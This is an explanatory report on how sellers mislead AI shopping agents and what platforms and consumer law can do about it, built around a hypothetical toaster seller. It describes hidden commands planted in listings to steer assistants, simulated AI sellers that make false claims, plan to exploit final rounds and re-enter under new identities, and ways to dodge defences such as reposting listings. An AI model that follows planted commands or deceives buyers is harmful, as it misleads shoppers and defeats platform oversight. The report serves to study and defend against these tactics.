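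In simulated markets of 30 competing sellers, this rule gave the best combined result for buyers and honest sellers with all four AI models tested. Honest sellers kept all their sales, compared with 91% under a flat penalty with no floor and 96% under two established rating systems.

The penalty alone hardly changed how often the AI sellers made false claims. False claims fell only when the researchers also told the seller, through a note added to its prompt after its rating dropped, that its last change was hurting sales. When the note stayed in the prompt, the share of added claims that were false fell by 57 and 62 percentage points for the two open models, by 17 points for GPT-4.1-mini, and by 34 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Sellers that got the note only once went back to making false claims after their ratings recovered.

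A marketplace could send such a note itself, and it might well correct an agent whose owner never meant to deceive anyone. A deliberate cheat can ignore the note but still loses sales. In the experiment, AI sellers told to lie as much as they could while staying under the floor misjudged it and their ratings collapsed, though they still misled 24% to 35% of buyers.

#### What complaints fail to reveal

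The rule works only on lies that buyers notice and report. If misled buyers complain less than 7.5% of the time, a seller can mislead every customer without penalty. Buyers are least likely to complain about claims they can't check, such as "organic", yet the study presents the rule as a remedy for those claims. A false ten-year warranty on the Marlow toaster would lead to hardly any complaints in the first two years.

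Honest small sellers are also more likely than large ones to exceed the floor by chance, even if their expected complaint rates are the same. If each order has a 5% chance of a mistaken complaint, an honest seller with 20 orders has a 26% chance of getting at least two, which puts it over the floor. With 1,000 orders, the chance of exceeding the floor is almost zero. A platform could avoid much of this by waiting for more orders before penalizing a new seller, but dishonest newcomers would get the same grace period.

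Rivals can exploit the floor too. If the Marlow has 100 orders and five mistaken complaints, a competitor can raise its complaint rate from 5% to 7.8% by buying three toasters and complaining about each one.

### Credit for supported facts

Penalties give a seller a reason to stop lying but no reason to write a more useful listing. Xu, Guo and Xiong (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Generative Engine*, add a reward. Their platform compares each page with its previous version and calculates a suspicion score:

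*suspicion* = (match with known manipulation patterns × size of the edit) − credit for supported facts

A revised page earns credit, up to a cap, for each fact that the old version supports and the new version makes easier to find. In one example, a page for earbuds earns credit for three facts, including an eight-hour battery life, but none for "expert-recommended". The platform places less suspicious pages earlier in the answering model's input and adds a warning about the patterns it has found.

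In each of the simulations' five rounds, a seller rewrote pages and the platform adjusted its defence. The table gives the results for shopping questions answered by Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The first column of numbers shows the share of the rewritten pages' visibility that the defence removed, and the second compares their final visibility with their visibility before any rewriting.

| Defence | Visibility removed (%) | Change from original visibility (%) | Sum |
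|---|---|---|---|
| Warning and reordering only | 2.7 | −2.0 | 0.7 |
| Removing suspicious pages | 50.2 | −50.8 | −0.6 |
| Deleting suspect phrases | −1.0 | 0.0 | −1.0 |
| Credit for facts plus penalty | 14.4 | +2.2 | 16.6 |

Xu and colleagues judge defences by the sum, and their own had the highest sum in all nine combinations of three answering models and three question sets. But the sum is a poor measure of protection because, algebraically, it can be positive only if the rewrites would have gained visibility without the defence. The figures imply that rewriting would have raised visibility by about 19% in the last row and by less than 1% in the others, so the other three defences had almost no gain to remove.

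Direct ratings of quality are more informative. An AI judge gave the rewritten pages an average score of 0.760 under the new rule, compared with 0.724 to 0.741 under the others. It rated their factual accuracy at 0.820, compared with 0.778 to 0.788. The answers scored only slightly higher, at 0.520 compared with 0.506 to 0.515. The credit and the penalty both mattered, because sellers gamed the credit when the researchers removed the penalty.

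The larger problem for shopping is that an earlier version of a listing is not evidence about the product. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that a false claim can earn credit if it was in the earlier version. A seller could therefore quietly add a false ten-year warranty in one edit and feature it in the next. The truthful Marlow rewrite would earn nothing for describing the wide slots and high-lift lever, because the original listing mentioned neither. Checking claims against documents that the seller supplies doesn't solve the problem, because many false claims escaped the penalty when the simulated sellers published support pages for their own inventions.

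New listings earn no credit because they have no earlier version, so honest newcomers rank behind established sellers who have credit. Under the published procedure, new listings also get no suspicion, because the size of the edit counts as zero. A manipulator can therefore escape a bad score by deleting a listing and reposting it.

### Deposits and new identities

A deposit puts a seller's money at risk if a claim is false. In the simulated market of Lei and colleagues, a seller earned $4 by selling a high-quality product honestly and $6 by passing off a low-quality one as high quality. Sellers could back a high-quality claim with an $8 deposit. A buyer who proved the claim false received the deposit minus a $1 fee. Losing the deposit turned the seller's $6 gain into a $2 loss.

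With deposits, sales of misrepresented products fell from an average of 45.8 per run to 14.0, and honest trade grew enough that sellers' total profit rose by about a third. With these payoffs, lying earns less than honest high-quality trade once buyers challenge more than a quarter of false claims. The deposits worked less well when sellers were told that a price war was under way. Misrepresented sales then averaged 8.0 per run with deposits and 9.8 without, a difference well within the variation between runs.

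Deposits deter sellers whose lies buyers can prove soon after the purchase, but they are expensive for sellers who make long-term promises. Suppose Marlow honestly offered a ten-year warranty and had to leave $16 on deposit for each toaster. If tying up money costs 10% a year, the deposit would use up the $8 profit in five years. A large manufacturer can borrow more cheaply than a new one, so the requirement favours established brands.

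Ratings alone give little protection against sellers who plan to leave. Lei and colleagues asked AI sellers in a market without deposits what they intended to do. All of them planned to exploit the final rounds, and 63% planned to return under a new identity.

Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026), in *Tempting the Agent*, show that a good reputation can even make cheating more attractive. In their model, a seller can cheat once, lose its reputation and start again. When reputations change slowly, a better one increases the temptation to cheat if:

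θ > *f* / (1 − β)

θ is the share of current business that the seller can take by cheating, *f* is the share it earns from honest trade in each round, and β is the seller's patience, which Hu writes as δ. Marlow earns $8 on a $64 toaster, so *f* is 12.5%. If a seller can take the full payment and ship nothing, θ is 1 and the condition holds for any β below 0.875. An established manufacturer is more patient than that, but the owner of a disposable account may not be. The owner can also steal more as the account's good rating attracts more orders.

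Deposits reduce what such a seller can take, but they also make honest trade less profitable. Gatta and colleagues find that a deposit helps reputation keep sellers honest only if tying up a dollar for one round costs less than 1 − β.

Identity checks can deter manipulation by making it more expensive for a banned seller to start again. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) proposes that every trading agent have a permanent identifier tied to its owner's verified legal identity and, for high-stakes tasks, a forfeitable bond. In the earlier Marlow example, manipulation brought in $315 a month. At a 30% monthly chance of detection, replacing a closed account would have to cost more than $1,050 to outweigh that gain. A check that links new accounts to banned owners could raise the cost that far, unless an owner can cheaply borrow someone else's name.

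This deters people who run many disposable accounts, but does little about a company that has only one account and doesn't know its AI agent invented a warranty. Honest newcomers face paperwork and delay, which are usually easier to bear than a deposit that grows with sales.

### Holding back payment

In *Understanding Account Level Reserves*, an Amazon employee posting as Micah_Amazon explains that the company normally holds the money from a sale until seven days after delivery, to cover refunds, claims and disputed card payments. Amazon may hold the money longer for accounts it considers risky, and may at first hold all of a new seller's funds.

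Amazon moved more sellers to this schedule on March 12, 2026. *DD+7 March 12, 2026*, a notice posted by Seller_ir2sdQjTkfjTh, gives the example of an item sold on January 1 and delivered on January 3, for which the seller can withdraw the money on January 11. Sellers replying to the notice objected that Amazon would earn interest on their money, and some with long clean records asked why the change applied to them. EcommerceBytes' *Uncertainty as Amazon Sellers Brace for Expected Cashflow Crunch from DD+7* reports that Amazon warned of a one-time cash-flow impact.

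If Marlow sold 100 toasters a month, a ten-day payment delay would hold back about $2,100 of its money. That is a nuisance for an established company but could stop a new one from buying its next batch of stock. But the delay also makes it hard to profit from goods that never arrive, arrive broken or obviously differ from the listing. It works much like the reserves that banks held against risky merchants in the spam trade. It doesn't deter a false warranty, because the seller is paid long before the toaster fails.

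### Ranking by what happens after the sale

A platform can also rank products by outcomes such as returns and repeat purchases, which are harder to fake than a description. A missing rating can also be informative. *Learning from Online Ratings* (Hui, Klein and Stahl, 2024) notes that unhappy buyers are less willing to leave a rating than happy ones.

Chicago Booth's *Making Bid for More Accurate eBay Seller Profiles* describes a measure that Nosko and Tadelis built on this idea. It divides a seller's positive ratings by all of the seller's sales. For example, two sellers with 99 positive ratings and one negative both appear 99% positive, but if one made 120 sales and the other 150, the measure gives about 83% for the first and 66% for the second. Nosko and Tadelis tested the measure by changing eBay's search ranking for some users.

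For toasters, a high return rate would help reveal a seller who exaggerates the width of the slots, because buyers notice when they first use the toaster, but it wouldn't reveal poor durability. Repeat purchases are more useful for ranking coffee or toothpaste than toasters. Sellers can also lower their return rate by making returns difficult, so the platform has to control the return process for the rate to be useful.

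Fairness to sellers is a separate problem. *Designing Quality Certificates* (2025), a study of eBay, notes that buyers' reports reflect their experience well but depend partly on things sellers can't control, which may discourage effort. Sellers have more control over what appears in administrative records, such as how often they cancel orders, but these records cover less of what buyers care about.

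A new product has no outcomes to rank it by. A platform can show each one to a limited number of shoppers, at the risk that some buy a bad product. A good seller can speed this up by paying for honest feedback, whether positive or negative. In *Buying Reputation as a Signal of Quality*, Li, Tadelis and Zhou (2016) found that items offering such rewards on the Chinese marketplace Taobao had nearly 30% higher sales. They reason that only sellers of good products should want to pay for truthful reviews. Such reviews would hurt a seller of bad products, unlike the five-star reviews that Amazon sellers bought.

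### What the platform earns by enforcing

All these tools cost the platform money, and it may profit from the sellers it would punish. Advertising gives it the strongest reason to be lenient, since a maker of poor toasters may pay more for a prominent place. Commission gives it a weaker reason. If a false claim moves a sale from one $64 toaster to another, the platform earns the same commission, and it may lose that commission if the buyer returns the toaster. It gains only when the claim persuades people to spend more.

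A platform can also lose money by tolerating misleading listings, because shoppers who stop trusting it may leave. Suppose a marketplace earns $150 a year from a regular shopper, and tolerating these listings brings in an extra $2 in advertising for each misled buyer. The platform loses money if more than about 1.3% of those buyers leave for a year. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a few departures can outweigh the extra advertising revenue when shoppers notice the deception and have somewhere else to go. But if the toaster fails three years later, the buyer may blame the manufacturer and keep using the platform.

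A platform can also be too strict. Removing suspicious pages halved the visibility of rewritten pages in the Gemini test. Xu and colleagues find that removal becomes the preferred policy in their shopping tests only when the platform values suppressing manipulation at least 1.5 times as much as keeping creators visible. They call this short-sighted because creators who lose their audience have less reason to supply content.

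#### Whether competition helps buyers

If one assistant tolerates false claims, a shopper can in principle switch to another. Zheng, Hong and colleagues (2026) study a version of this in *Toward User-Centered Agentic Recommendation*, where a personal agent collects offers from several platforms' agents and picks one for its user. Platforms can exaggerate how well an item fits the user, and the agent learns the true fit only for items the user consumes.

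Competition alone doesn't make the platforms honest in this model. If the personal agent believes every claim, the platforms can all end up claiming a perfect match, which leaves the agent choosing at random. The agent can fix this by recording how much each platform has exaggerated in the past and subtracting that amount from that platform's new claims.

With this correction, users in a simulated market of 16 platforms ended up better off than if they had stayed with their original platform, by 0.048 on a scale from 0 to 1, though about a third of them were worse off. In a second market built from Amazon data, the result was between −0.016 and 0.0004, which shows no clear benefit.

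The gain in the first market was the average over 4,096 choices per user, and after 64 choices users were still worse off on average. The number of choices needed to guarantee a benefit grows in proportion to the number of platforms. Nobody buys a product like a toaster often enough to make that many choices. An assistant could learn faster by pooling all its users' experience, which the model doesn't allow, but sellers could then try to corrupt the pooled data with fake buyers.

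### Marketplaces and independent assistants

Most of these measures depend on information or money that passes through a marketplace and not through an independent assistant.

| Measure | Marketplace | Independent assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Complaint penalty | Receives complaints and knows the number of orders | Has to ask users how the purchase turned out |
| Credit for supported facts | Stores every version of a listing | Can store feeds, but needs its own copies of web pages |
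| Deposit | Can deduct it from payouts | Needs sellers to agree to pay |
| Identity check | Can require it to open an account | Can require it for direct feeds, but not for pages found on the web |
| Delayed payout | Already holds the money | Usually has no control over the payment |
| Ranking by returns | Handles the returns | Relies on users or on figures from the shop |

An independent assistant could ask users a few weeks after each purchase whether the product matched its description. It would then have its own complaint and order counts, though only from users who reply. It could also rank a product higher when the shop selling it has reliable buyer protection, and so benefit from checks it can't carry out itself.

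A shopping assistant's main punishment is to stop recommending the seller. If Marlow makes $8 profit on each toaster and sells 1,000 a month, 100 of them through the assistant, exclusion costs it $800 a month. If a marketplace that handled all its sales closed its account, it would lose $8,000 a month. Exclusion hurts more as more people shop through the assistant. An assistant that covers many shops can also exclude a seller's listings in all of them at once, if it can tell which listings belong to that seller.

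## Marketplace rules and consumer law

When a platform excludes a seller, it usually relies on its published rules. Amazon, OpenAI and Google all forbid false claims about products. Among their main rules for sellers and site owners, only Google's search policies mention manipulating AI answers. Lying to a shopping agent probably breaks consumer law as well. It is much less clear whether a command to the agent breaks the law if it contains no lie, and no court or regulator in the United States, the EU or the UK appears to have decided such a case.

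### What the platforms forbid

The March 2025 version of Amazon's *Product detail page rules* requires product information to be accurate and bans testimonials, promotional material and all code except line breaks. The ban on code prohibits a seller from hiding a command to an AI agent in a code comment, but the seller could still type one in plain words at the end of a long description. The rules don't mention text written for AI, so Amazon would have to rely on a general requirement, such as the one that descriptions help customers understand the product. A seller that breaks the listing standards can lose its selling privileges temporarily or permanently.

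OpenAI's *Commerce policies*, updated on September 29, 2026, forbid merchants from misrepresenting a product's key characteristics or using fake reviews. They don't mention hidden instructions, although OpenAI can remove a listing for any reason. OpenAI's plugin rules specifically forbid descriptions that manipulate how the model chooses between plugins, and give the example of telling the model to prefer one plugin over others. A toaster listing could likewise tell the model to prefer that toaster, but the merchant rules have no equivalent clause.

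Google has separate rules for product listings and web pages. Its *Misrepresentation* policy for free product listings bans inaccurate offers. Google can suspend violators without warning and then ban them permanently, and it reinstates accounts only in compelling circumstances. A seller who advertises a false warranty therefore risks a severe penalty, but the policy doesn't mention AI agents or hidden text.

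Google's spam policies for web pages cover attempts to manipulate generative AI responses in its search engine. They also ban hidden text meant to manipulate search engines, but allow hidden text that helps people who use screen readers. Google added the reference to AI on May 15, 2026, and PPC Land reports that this clarified existing rules without creating new ones. The policies don't mention "prompt injection", but their wording is broad enough to include it.

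| Where the text appears | Do the rules name AI manipulation? | Do they name hidden text? | Main sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon product page | No | No, but they ban code | Loss of selling privileges |
| OpenAI product listing | No | No | Removal of the listing or limits on the merchant |
| Google free product listing | No | No | Account suspension without warning |
| Web page in Google Search | Yes | Yes | Lower rank or removal from results |

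Google's penalties for planted articles vary by region. If a toaster maker places an article on a well-known news site mainly to benefit from that site's ranking, Google may manually penalize the page in most of the world. In the European Economic Area, Google may instead rank that part of the site separately from the rest.

### Consumer law and its penalties

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a general ban on unfair or deceptive practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choice. The FTC does not have to prove intent, but it usually cannot fine a company for a first breach of this ban.

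The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can impose fines under its 2024 rule on reviews and testimonials, which took effect that October. The rule bans fake reviews, including those written by AI, and paying for reviews on the condition that they are positive or negative. The fine for each knowing violation can be up to $53,088 at the 2025 rate. In December 2025 the FTC sent warning letters to ten companies about possible violations.

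The rule is hard to apply to product feeds because a merchant can enter a false average rating, such as 4.9, without writing any individual review. The general ban on deception covers a false rating more clearly, but it doesn't carry the automatic threat of a fine.

In a similar FTC case in 2023, the supplement maker Bountiful agreed to pay $600,000 over claims that it had got Amazon to display new products as variations of its bestsellers. The new products showed ratings and badges that the older ones had earned. Those fields would have misled an AI agent in the same way as a person. The FTC considered including this practice, called review hijacking, in the 2024 rule but left it out.

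The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive bans misleading and aggressive practices, and it lists commissioning fake reviews among the practices that are always unfair. When several countries investigate an infringement together, national law must set the maximum fine at no less than 4% of the trader's turnover in the countries concerned.

On November 11, 2026, the European Commission proposed replacing the directive with a regulation, the *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), which would keep the existing bans and add new ones. According to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the Commission could itself fine traders up to 6% of worldwide turnover for certain widespread infringements. The rules would apply 12 months after entering into force. The European Parliament and the Council have yet to take positions.

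The proposal also addresses AI agents that act on people's behalf (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026, *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*). In *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) leave open whether it would protect consumers well when such agents are involved.

In the UK, the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 lets the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) fine companies up to £300,000 or 10% of global turnover, whichever is higher, without going to court. The consumer provisions, which took effect in April 2025, ban fake reviews outright and require sites that publish reviews to take reasonable steps against fakes. In June 2025, after an investigation under the older law, Amazon promised the CMA that it would act faster against fake reviews and review hijacking. Wilson Sonsini (2025) reports that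 the CMA's first enforcement actions under the new regime, announced in November 2025, concerned pricing practices.

### A false warranty that only the agent reads

Suppose Marlow puts the false ten-year warranty in its product feed. If the agent repeats the claim to the shopper, the case resembles ordinary false advertising. The case is harder if the agent ranks the Marlow first because of the warranty but tells the shopper only that it is a good toaster for bagels.

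The EU directive's wording favours the shopper because a practice can be misleading if it contains false information, even without proof that anyone believed it. The practice must also be likely to make the average consumer take a decision about a purchase that they would not otherwise have taken. The EU's Court of Justice has interpreted such decisions broadly enough to include entering a shop, so accepting a recommendation or opening the Marlow page should also count.

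It is less certain that consumer law covers a purchase the agent makes alone, because the shopper's only decision may have been to delegate. The legal scholar Christoph Busch argues that consumer law has to work when machines carry out transactions, according to *Paper Calls for Digital Fairness Act to Regulate Agentic AI*. He wants EU law to cover such agents explicitly.

A seller could argue that it misled only software. Consumer law considers how an average person would respond, and it has no standard for an average model. The same text can raise a product's rank with one model and lower it with another, so the seller could dispute even the likely effect on a purchase. The seller could also point out that the shopper approved the purchase on a page that stated the real warranty.

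The better argument is that the shopper still pays for a toaster they would not otherwise have bought. A seller who lies to a company's human purchasing agent deceives the company, and it would be strange if replacing that person with software made the lie lawful. Software isn't fully a legal agent, but the seller profits from the lie in the same way.

Britain's Fraud Act 2006 treats a false statement submitted to a machine as a representation, even if no human is involved. Prosecutors still have to prove dishonesty and an intention to gain or to cause a loss. The act undermines the claim that only a person can be lied to, though it doesn't settle what "misleading the consumer" means in consumer law.

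The CMA's *Agentic AI and consumers* (2026) also says recent enforcement shows that a technology's effect on consumers' decisions matters more than its novelty. But its guidance is mainly about businesses that use agents to deal with customers, so it only indirectly supports treating a lie to a buyer's agent as a lie to the buyer.

A seller is still responsible if its own AI invented the warranty. The CMA's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) says businesses are responsible if an agent they use does something illegal.

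### A command with no false statement

A seller can hide in a listing an instruction that tells a shopping assistant to favour the Marlow toaster, without making any false claim about the toaster. The instruction is still deceptive if, for example, the seller disguises it as a message from the assistant's operator. A plain instruction with no such disguise could be unlawful only on grounds other than deception.

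In the United States, that reason could be unfairness. The FTC must show that a practice causes or is likely to cause substantial harm, that consumers can't reasonably avoid the harm, and that benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh it. Shoppers can't avoid an instruction they never see, and the instruction has no obvious benefit. Substantial harm is harder to show. If the Marlow suits the buyer about as well as the toaster it displaced, each buyer loses little, although small losses can add up to substantial harm across many purchases.

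EU law has a similar general ban on conduct that falls short of professional diligence and materially distorts consumers' choices. Google's published ban on hidden text could help show what honest traders should know not to do, but breaking a platform's rule is not automatically illegal.

The proposed Digital Fairness Act would ban any trader from designing or running an online interface in a way likely to deceive or manipulate consumers. The comparable rule in the Digital Services Act covers only online platforms. A command hidden in Marlow's own web page might fall under the new ban, although it would manipulate the consumer only through the agent. A command in a product feed fits the ban less well, because a feed is a data file and may have no interface.

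British law also bans practices that fall short of professional diligence and affect consumers' decisions. The CMA could use that ban against a hidden command, but would probably need evidence that the command changed, or was likely to change, what people bought. Platforms can act sooner, since they can remove a listing without proving harm.

### True text that suits a model's bias

Suppose the Marlow's seller learns that a model favours descriptions that begin with dimensions, and moves the slot width to the first sentence. The new description is true and visible, and shoppers may find it useful. It is probably lawful in all three places, because choosing which true facts to emphasise is ordinary advertising.

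A listing can mislead by omission even if every statement in it is true. For example, a toaster listing that gave the width of the slots but concealed that the toaster couldn't lift small slices could create a deceptive overall impression. The omission would then make the listing unlawful, whether or not the seller had tuned the text for an AI model.

EU case law on human biases offers a partial comparison. In a 2024 case about the lender Compass Banca, the Court of Justice accepted that cognitive biases can impair an average consumer's judgement, but it didn't treat presenting a loan and an insurance policy together as automatically unfair. By analogy, text that exploits a model's bias toward listings that state dimensions would be unlawful only if the seller did something more, such as create a false impression.

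Platform rules are vaguer about this kind of text. Amazon lets sellers edit a page only to describe the product better or more accurately, so adding the slot width is clearly allowed. Rearranging the same facts purely to make a model more likely to choose the product might not be. Google's ban on trying to manipulate AI responses, if read literally, could also cover such tuning, but it could cover much ordinary SEO too.

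### Who bears the loss

If a product listed with a ten-year warranty fails in its third year, the buyer's best claim may be that the warranty is binding. EU law holds a company to the guarantee terms it advertised, even if the guarantee document is less generous, unless the company corrected the advertising before the sale. American law can also turn a seller's factual promise into an enforceable warranty, but courts disagree about whether the buyer must have relied on it. That disagreement would matter if only the buyer's AI agent had read the promise.

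A marketplace is less exposed to liability than the seller. EU law generally protects a marketplace that hosts illegal content without knowing about it. This protection doesn't cover consumer claims if the marketplace presents an offer in a way that makes an average buyer think the marketplace itself is selling the product. In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects platforms from most claims over content that others supply.

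An assistant usually writes its own recommendation, so it's unclear how far Section 230 protects its provider. In the closest well-known ruling, a Canadian tribunal in 2024 ordered Air Canada to pay a passenger about C$812 after its chatbot gave wrong information about fares. That chatbot described the airline's own service, whereas a shopping assistant such as OpenAI's would be repeating another company's claim. No court appears to have decided whether that difference protects the assistant's provider.

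OpenAI has already tried to move this cost to the seller. Its *Merchant Feed Terms of Service* (2026) require merchants to guarantee that their information is and will remain correct, and to cover OpenAI's losses from other people's claims about it. If a shopper won a case over the false warranty, OpenAI could seek to recover its losses from Marlow. It would recover little from a seller who has closed the account and spent the money. The terms also give no rights to third parties, so shoppers can't enforce the merchant's guarantee.

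A buyer can lose out on a mistaken purchase even when the product matches its listing. Suppose a hidden command leads an agent to buy the Marlow toaster instead of one that suits the buyer better. In the EU and the UK, the buyer can cancel most online purchases within 14 days of delivery, but often has to pay for return postage. American buyers have no general right to return an online purchase, so their options depend largely on the shop's policy.

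A contract made by a shopping agent will usually stand. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every American state has adopted, lets software form a contract even if no person reviewed its actions. The act also lets people undo some mistakes they make while dealing with a business's software, but it doesn't clearly cover mistakes by the buyer's own agent. An American whose agent bought the wrong product may therefore have to rely on a refund from the shop or the assistant's provider.

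### Sellers abroad

EU consumer law applies to any trader that targets people in the EU, wherever the trader is based. Collecting a fine is harder, because a foreign seller with few assets in Europe can ignore a penalty or close its account.

Fines based on turnover also deter small sellers less. A seller with 100 toaster sales a month at $64 takes in $76,800 a year, so a 4% fine would be about $3,100. National laws may allow more, and the UK avoids this problem with an alternative maximum of £300,000, but only if the authorities can find someone to pay.

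Lawmakers have therefore made marketplaces check who their sellers are. The EU's Digital Services Act requires marketplaces, except those run by small companies, to collect a trader's name, address, identity document and payment details before the trader can sell, and to try to verify them. In June 2025 the European Commission made AliExpress's commitments legally binding, including those on the traceability of its traders.

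The American INFORM Consumers Act applies only to sellers with at least 200 sales and $5,000 in revenue over a 12-month period. A seller who abandons each account after 150 sales never reaches that threshold.

These checks apply to marketplaces where the sale happens, but probably not to an assistant that only sends shoppers to a merchant's own checkout. If that merchant is abroad and disappears, the buyer's most practical remedy may be to dispute the card payment. A dispute can recover the price of a toaster that never arrived, but it is unlikely to help a buyer who learns years later that the warranty was false.
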